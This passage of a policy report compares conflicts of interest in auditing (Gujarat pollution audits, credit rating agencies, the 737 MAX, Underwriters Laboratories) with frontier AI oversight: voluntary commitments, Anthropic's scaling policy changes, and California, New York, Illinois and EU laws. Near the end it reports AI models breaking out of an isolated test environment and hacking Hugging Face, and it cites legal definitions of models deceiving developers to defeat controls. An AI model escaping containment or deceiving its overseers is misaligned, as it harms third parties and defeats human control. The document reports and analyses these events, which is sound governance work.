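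Accuracy bonuses and back-checks both seem to have helped. When the bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, although it had been falling until then. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked at an ordinary plant also became more accurate at such plants. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else could have caused these changes.

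The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits, very tentatively, at $7,300. Two years is too short to know whether the auditors would eventually have started colluding with the colleges. The reform also did nothing about plants that avoided the system. Roughly three in ten submitted no audit in a given year under either set of rules.

### Credit ratings: a customer who can go elsewhere

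Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans together and sold investors claims on the repayments. Investors who couldn't judge these securities relied on credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a debt is to be repaid. The banks chose the agencies and paid them. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, compared this to letting one of the parties in court pay the judge's salary. His Senate subcommittee had investigated the two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P).

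A bank that disliked one credit rating agency's rating could take its business to another. Levin quoted an S&P analyst who complained of having to "massage" the figures for risky mortgages "to preserve market share". Bankers pressed agencies to remove analysts who resisted them, and the agencies sometimes kept those analysts off deals. Froeba (2010), who had worked at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he blamed a "cultural revolution" that senior managers there had imposed.

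The rating agencies could have insisted on seeing more. In early 2007, a banker at UBS wouldn't cooperate with analysts who were rating a security called Vertical, and one S&P analyst wrote that such deals were unlikely to perform. Both agencies still gave its four safest layers the top grade, AAA, and downgraded the security six months later. But some of the data they needed didn't exist. Risky new kinds of mortgage had replaced the traditional thirty-year loan, and no one had a long record of how often borrowers defaulted on them, so the agencies relied on assumptions that proved wrong.

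Almost no one could punish a careless credit rating agency. The US Securities and Exchange Commission supervised the agencies, but the law barred it from evaluating their models. According to Levin, investors couldn't sue even over a reckless rating. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts how the two agencies eventually settled with the US government over inflated mortgage ratings, but only after the damage was done.

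The failure became public in July 2007, when both agencies downgraded hundreds of mortgage securities within days of each other. By 2010, they had cut 93% of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 to junk. A later report by Levin's subcommittee said the mass downgrades were, perhaps more than any other single event, the "immediate trigger" of the crisis (Insurance Journal, 2011).

It's less clear how much of this happened because the issuers paid. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) studied S&P's decision in 1974 to charge bond issuers instead of investors, as Moody's already did. Before the switch, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds, and afterwards the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain, because the expected fees were higher or the borrower was weaker.

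Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies started charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that charged investors. Levin himself quoted a 1995 article, published two decades after S&P's switch, which said that company treasurers could neither control the agencies nor escape them. Payment by issuers seems to have been tolerable for ordinary company bonds, but it became dangerous when agencies earned a great deal of money from rating a new and poorly understood product.

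Charging investors for credit ratings isn't a complete remedy, because they may also want a particular answer. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that ratings paid for by investors were likely to be biased in favour of those clients' existing positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

### The 737 MAX: a regulator that relied on the company

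Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing had done much of the checking. The FAA delegated part of certification to manufacturers under a programme mandated by Congress, as Good Morning America explained. Boeing selected and paid the employees, called authorized representatives, who acted on the agency's behalf. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the company came to certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself.

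There was a good reason to delegate, and it was Shavell's point about knowledge: Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any official could.

The representatives could see almost everything, but they had reasons to keep quiet. In internal surveys, 39% reported "undue pressure" from managers and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Business Jet Traveler reported that in 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but didn't pass them on to the FAA, and that Boeing failed to change the design adequately.

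Boeing also withheld a test pilot's finding from its regulator, the FAA, according to ASIS International. The pilot had judged a problem with MCAS, the software that later pushed down the noses of both aircraft, to be "catastrophic". Congressional investigators called Boeing's failure to share the finding inexcusable but accepted that no rule had required it to do so.

More information might not have been enough, because the FAA didn't always act on what its own staff knew. Its managers overruled the agency's technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA could have punished Boeing severely by refusing to certify the aircraft, but that power did little good while its managers deferred to the company.

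The problems became undeniable only after people had died. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions, its lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the underlying report, but Congress still passed a law in 2020 that limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and gave whistleblowers more protection.

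Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said of the MAX that "it was compliant and not safe". Even an honest audit can only find breaches of the standard that the auditor applies, so it will miss dangers that the standard doesn't cover. Still, commercial aviation has an exceptional safety record, and delegation was part of the system that produced it. The MAX is evidence against a regulator that can't or won't question its delegates, rather than against all delegation.

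### Underwriters Laboratories: buyers who need the certificate to be right

The example of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) suggests that a checker can be paid by the companies it checks and still do honest work. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who were paying for fires caused by faulty electrical equipment. Manufacturers choose to submit their products and pay for the tests, much as banks chose and paid the rating agencies.

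The people who relied on UL's certificate, however, had good reason to care whether it was accurate, since an insurer that trusted a bad label might have to pay for a fire. If insurers and buyers stopped trusting the UL mark, manufacturers would stop paying for it, so UL would risk its whole business by being lenient with one client. UL's engineers can also examine the product itself, and its inspectors visit factories to check that later units match the tested sample. UL can withdraw the mark if the units don't match.

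Rating agencies had reputations to protect too, but that didn't restrain them. One likely reason is that a mortgage security could look sound for years, whereas fires are frequent enough for insurers to learn quickly which products cause them. Levin described a banker who answered an awkward question with "IBG-YBG", meaning "I'll be gone, you'll be gone".

The other likely reason is that the law guaranteed demand for ratings. Some pension funds couldn't hold bonds below a certain grade, and banks' capital requirements depended partly on ratings, so issuers needed good grades whether or not the grades were accurate. This complicates the case for compulsory AI audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that product testing has often needed a legal mandate before every company would take part. But a mandate also gives lenient auditors a steady supply of customers, unless someone checks their work.

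The evidence for UL's success is much weaker than the evidence for the failures. *Frontier AI Auditing*, co-written by someone who works for UL's commercial arm, reports that the mark appears on 22 billion products a year. This shows that companies want the mark, but only independent re-tests of certified products could show how often UL makes mistakes.

### When outside checks work

Who pays the auditor seems to matter less than whether the payer can reward a favourable answer. The central fund in Gujarat had nothing to gain from a false report. UL's clients could gain from one, but UL had more to lose than any single client could offer. A company that can dismiss its auditor has the same kind of influence as one that pays it, which is why the Gujarat reform stopped plants from doing either.

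AI evaluators can depend on a developer without taking its money, since an evaluator such as METR can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that evaluators may therefore feel pressure to avoid findings that could make them lose access to the next model. A developer that chooses its evaluators, and can stop inviting them, has some of the power that Gujarat's plants had over their auditors.

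Random assignment would need some changes to work for AI. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need a long time to understand a client, as in financial auditing. A frontier developer's systems probably take at least as long to learn as a company's accounts. A regulator would also have few qualified evaluators to draw from.

Back-checks can deter false reports without repeating every audit. If the colleges have a 20% chance of back-checking each plant, and an auditor invents readings at ten plants, they have an 89% chance of re-measuring at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But the back-check must test whether the auditor was right, not just whether the paperwork is complete.

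American financial auditing shows what can go wrong when firms pay their own auditors. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before collapsing in a fraud scandal. Congress responded by creating a body to inspect auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that this body's inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about auditors who tick boxes and risk missing larger problems.

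Checkers also need direct access to what they are checking. In Gujarat the colleges took their own samples, but the FAA relied heavily on the information Boeing chose to pass on. Someone must also act on the problems that checkers find. If the regulator in Gujarat had ignored violations, the reform would still have made reports more honest, but it probably wouldn't have made the air or water cleaner.

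### Why AI is harder to audit

Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and auditors and colleges measured the pollutants in the same way. If their readings were far apart, the auditor had probably cheated or done poor work. AI has no agreed standard of this kind. Two competent evaluators could give the same model different tests and honestly disagree about whether it is dangerous, so a disagreement wouldn't show that either had been lenient. A back-checker could still catch invented results by repeating a specific test or confirming that the evaluator had carried it out, but these checks wouldn't catch a poor choice of tests.

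The lack of past losses that makes AI catastrophes hard to insure also makes the risk hard to audit. Aviation has decades of data on crashes and near misses, and UL's insurers had records of fire claims. An AI auditor who estimates the chance of a catastrophe is more like a rating agency in 2006, grading a new kind of mortgage without a record of defaults. Even an auditor with no conflict of interest could be badly wrong, and it might take years for anyone to find out. For now, auditors can check whether a developer's safeguards exist and work as described with more confidence than they can estimate how likely a disaster is.

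AI systems also change much faster than factories or aircraft. In Gujarat, a college could return ten days after the auditor and expect to find much the same plant. AI developers may alter a model or the software around it every few weeks, and *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that some have updated models during an evaluation, invalidating the earlier results. Some have also switched to weaker versions when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluators. A back-checker who got a different result might therefore have tested a different system. To make back-checks meaningful, developers would have to keep a copy of the exact version the first evaluator tested and tell auditors whenever they changed the version in use.

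## Developers' own promises and invited testing, 2023 to early 2026

In 2023, no American or British regulator could have audited a frontier developer the way Gujarat audits its factories. Governments and many safety researchers tried a quicker approach, in which developers would publish rules for their own conduct and invite outsiders to test new models before release.

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) listed "red teaming" among them, meaning that the companies' own staff and outsiders would attack the models to find dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking. Some called for third-party oversight, but PBS's *White House sets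 AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that the commitments didn't specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, welcomed the promises as a first step that had to lead to binding rules.

Anthropic went further that September with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier developer. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, the company singled out its promise to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which set out the general idea, METR predicted that wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk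 of catastrophe, but it expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

The promises became more ambitious in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Nobody could penalise a company that broke this promise. Williams and Freund, researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, later counted 12 companies with such a framework, including Anthropic (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). On that count, at least four of the 16 still had none in early 2026.

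### How an if-then commitment works

A framework of this kind rests on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, such as the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer must have a set of safeguards ready. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer stops training the model or withholds it until they are.

A supporter argued in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a forum post from the time, that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on such a rule. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever reach the threshold gives up nothing by promising to stop there.

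Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined, intending to define them later. Under one threshold, Anthropic had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its models had begun to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly. Anthropic (2026) explained that it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Since October 2024 its policy had required it to make the case that a model was still well short of the threshold. It couldn't do so for Opus 4, so it switched on the safeguards.

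Some of the safeguards were classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Others protected the model's weights from theft, for example by limiting how much data could leave the company's systems. Anthropic had these safeguards ready, so it did not need to pause.

Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of whether AI helps people do the relevant biology, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. If-then commitments work most smoothly when a test gives a clear yes or no, and Anthropic didn't have such a result in biology.

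The episode is still the best evidence that a company can bind itself to some extent. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that departments with other priorities had to build the classifiers into the product, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partner companies to run the classifiers too. He believes Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether this was worth the effort. His account is an insider's, and no outsider has been able to check what Anthropic would have done without the policy.

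### The terms of invited testing

Outsiders who tested models before release did so on the developer's terms. OpenAI let METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, test GPT-4 before its launch in March 2023. According to OpenAI's documentation, the testers couldn't train the model further and never had the version released to the public, which was better at some of the relevant skills.

Many people nevertheless mistook METR for an official inspector. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* said that METR should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. METR described its work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements and without the access a proper evaluation would have needed.

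Government testers had more standing than private evaluators but no more power. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October. The two institutes published their findings in November.

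The time outside testers had with new models varied widely. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had had six months to test GPT-4, but that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with the later model o3. METR had about four weeks with GPT-5 that summer. OpenAI also gave METR sensitive information about the model, on the condition that OpenAI's legal and communications staff approve METR's report before publication. METR said it had not accepted this condition for any other report on its website.

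Some secrecy is justified, because a company will not share its methods again with an evaluator that leaks them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, covering both its relationships with developers and access to unreleased models. But a developer with the right to approve an evaluator's report has a power that even Gujarat's plants formally lacked, because their auditors had to report to the state.

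### How well companies kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded the 16 companies that had by then signed the White House commitments. They scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

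These figures measure what companies disclosed more directly than what they did. A company that had excellent security but never described it would score zero, and companies have good reason to say little about security.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that called in 2023 for a pause in AI development, takes a broader approach in its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades companies' safety practices, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The panel judged companies against its own view of good practice, so a low grade may mean that a company promised too little rather than that it broke its word.

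### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy. Earlier versions had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and the promise to pause that it implied.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3. But it moved the more demanding measures, such as security able to stop most state-backed thieves, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It would follow these only if others did, or if it had a clear lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out three situations in which competitors affect what it will do:

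| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor is close | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety | Yes, until it does |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

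For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The table doesn't cover a race in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The race model predicts the greatest pressure to cut safety in this situation, and the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to any delay there.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that the company will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only employees use, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that danger. If Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term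 Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

The policy also improves the terms for outside reviewers. They receive an almost complete version of the Risk Report, can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. But Anthropic doesn't have to use them unless a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic selects the reviewers and decides whether both conditions apply. It has invited reviews when it didn't have to, including METR's critical review of the February 2026 report.

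#### The company's reasons

Anthropic described a collective action problem: if it stopped development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

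The company also admitted that parts of its original plan had failed. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alert other companies and governments, but the test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case for action, and the US government had turned against regulation. Some safeguards that the higher levels seemed to require were also out of reach. The research organisation RAND had concluded in a study that no one could yet protect model weights against the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

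Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave a further reason that concerns honesty more than competition. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required it to stop or slow down, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models weren't capable enough or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a company has a reason to reach the convenient verdict when the other one would bring a severe penalty, much as Gujarat's plants had a reason to want readings just under the limit.

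The change came the same week Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic relaxed its restrictions on military use. An unnamed source denied any connection, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the revision in February 2025, a year before the dispute, which supports the denial.

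#### Had Anthropic broken a promise?

Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and its promise to pause was conditional from the start. METR originally suggested that a developer might carry on if others were racing ahead dangerously, provided it said openly that its work was no longer safe. Williams and Freund traced how Anthropic's version of this exception grew. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

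But many people had understood the promise as firm, and Anthropic's employees had encouraged them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger later defended himself by saying he had claimed only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines couldn't move.

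Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise simply because it had made it. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said that people who break promises should be held accountable. Mowshowitz agreed, and gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to act on it. But he worried that if the company could withdraw a commitment once it became hard to keep, outsiders would have less reason to believe the next one, and competitors would have less reason to make demanding promises of their own.

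Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the wrong impression. He still thinks rigid promises do harm when the people making them can't foresee the circumstances, because employees end up putting off more useful work to satisfy the wording. He compares the new goals to a runner trying for a personal best, who will run faster than if they tried for the world record. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had reviewed an early draft. He took the change as a sign that Anthropic believes it has to go into "triage mode", because methods for assessing and reducing risk aren't keeping up with capabilities, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

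Williams and Freund were initially hostile to the revision but came to favour it mildly. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and preferred an honest policy to one it would abandon under pressure. But they warned that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic would still largely be assessing itself.

They also thought a valuable signal had been lost. A company that stops work at great cost is believable when it warns of danger, but one that reports a high risk while defending the release is not. Karnofsky replies that a pause in the current political climate would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. No frontier developer had paused on these grounds, so neither side could point to an example.

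### What competition does to a promise

Anthropic kept its promise to apply ASL-3 safeguards, which by its own account came at a reasonable cost. It withdrew its promise to pause once its leaders expected that keeping it could mean years of delay, though no model had yet required a pause. One company's history can't establish a rule, but this is what the economics of external costs would predict. A voluntary promise can get a company to take precautions somewhat more expensive than it would otherwise choose, but it is much less likely to hold when keeping it would mean losing the company's place in the market.

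A company can stop without having promised to, and Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. A promise is meant to give competitors, customers and governments something they can rely on. Frequent changes make a promise harder to rely on, and the changelog of Anthropic's policy lists four more versions between April and July 2026.

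Promises that depend on what competitors do work only if each company can see what the others are doing. Karnofsky says that Anthropic finds it very hard to learn how well its competitors control their risks, or even how capable their unreleased models are. An outside evaluator with access to several developers could supply some of this information. But Karnofsky also says that some companies close behind the leaders would treat anyone else's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, the information wouldn't be enough, because those companies wouldn't want to join even an agreement that was easy to check, and someone would have to compel them.

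Anthropic's policy similarly states that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. This could take the form of national regulation. Williams and Freund replied that, by this logic, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for strong laws than it was. Karnofsky was unsure whether regulators would dismiss the recommendations in version 3.0 as empty talk or conclude that "We can't leave this up to the companies", which he believes is true.

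## The first laws on frontier AI and how they have worked

California's legislature had tried to compel the companies well before Karnofsky wrote that, when it passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the largest models put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. It would also have required them to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The governor and legislature would have appointed a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to oversee the rules, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, backed the bill. Wiener argued that governments tend to wait until a technology does harm and then regret waiting.

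Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The bill covered models based on the amount and cost of the computing used to train them. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even for the most basic tasks, and didn't consider whether a model was used in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about where AI was heading, but he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

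A size threshold is crude, but a developer can tell before training whether a model will exceed it. Nobody can know in advance everything that people will do with a general-purpose model, and the model may be dangerous inside the company before it has any customers. Newsom evidently came to accept this kind of threshold. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which also applies only to models that took a very large amount of computing to train. The new law mostly requires developers to publish what they are doing, and it has no shutdown requirement or oversight board.

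### What the state laws require

California's *SB 53* (2025) places most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they handle ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part.

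A catastrophic risk, for this purpose, is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

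SB 53 also requires a large developer to send the state's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential. Employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents may report dangers to the Attorney General, and the company may not punish them for it.

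New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the bill would have barred developers from releasing any model they judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it in December 2025 but negotiated an amendment, which she signed in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

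The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains no such ban. It repeats much of SB 53, often word for word, and adds a regulator. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York from 1 January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of that office's costs. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the office doesn't have to approve the model, so the system is closer to a register than a licence. But the office can write rules, and it may consider requiring more reports than the law lists.

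Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 under SB 315, which became law in July 2026 as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Neither California nor New York requires this, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can make it read them on site and forbid copies. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

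These terms rule out the crudest ways of buying a favourable audit, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that much of the conflict of interest will remain. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. The audit provisions don't require random assignment of auditors or back-checks of their work.

### The European Union's law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models whatever the developer's revenue. Every developer must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the developer of a model that poses systemic risk must also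 evaluate it, attack it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack. Developers that release such a model's weights openly still have these duties.

A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts drew it up after consulting widely, and the EU published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they meet their legal duties. The Act doesn't require an outside evaluator, but the Code calls for signatories to use one unless their model is similar to others whose safety is established or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

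On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained enforcement powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose large fines, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The table below takes Illinois's penalties from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
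|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the developer must do | Publish and follow its own safety framework; summarise risk assessments | The same, and file a disclosure statement | The same as in New York, and hire an auditor | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks and secure it |
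| Outside evaluators | Optional, but the developer must disclose their role | As in California | Compulsory yearly audit | Optional under the Act; expected under the Code |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| What the authorities can do | Review reports; sue for penalties | Also write rules | Review reports and audits; sue for penalties | Demand information; test, restrict or recall models |
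| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Ordinary citizens can't sue a developer for breaking the New York or Illinois law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's law doesn't explicitly bar such suits, but only the Attorney General can seek its penalties.

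### A safety plan that the developer writes

None of the three state laws sets a maximum level of risk. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, but lets the developer choose the approach. For example, a company must explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't set a minimum number of outside assessments or list what they should cover. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have gone further, but the governors did not accept either bill as written.

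In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long defence of this choice. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and they must disclose enough for officials to check their claims.

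Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework or makes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could lawfully drop a promise to pause.

Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer with a vague framework is harder to fine than one with exact thresholds and dates. New York's law requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", which should help a little. The Illinois audit has the same limitation, because the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework and met the law's other requirements. A company with a weak framework could pass the audit even if its model, like the 737 MAX, was compliant but unsafe.

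The American fines are also much smaller than the cost of serious precautions. In the earlier example, a developer declined to spend $500 million a year on safety. A fine of $1 million per violation wouldn't change that decision unless the state could prove hundreds of violations a year. SB 53 may have more influence through the courts. It leaves other legal remedies intact, so a victim's lawyer could use a company's own framework as evidence of what proper care required.

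European law gives developers less discretion. A developer initially chooses its own methods, but it has a legal duty to reduce systemic risk, and the Commission can require more if it decides the developer hasn't done enough.

### SB 53's first year

The first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the breach didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

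The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" makes this unsurprising. It covers four things:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

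A model can therefore break into another company's computers without any duty to report it, if nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. New York and Illinois copied the definition almost word for word. Their 72-hour deadline would not apply to a similar attack, though New York's office might be able to require reports through its rules.

Wiener said that Newsom should have signed the original bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

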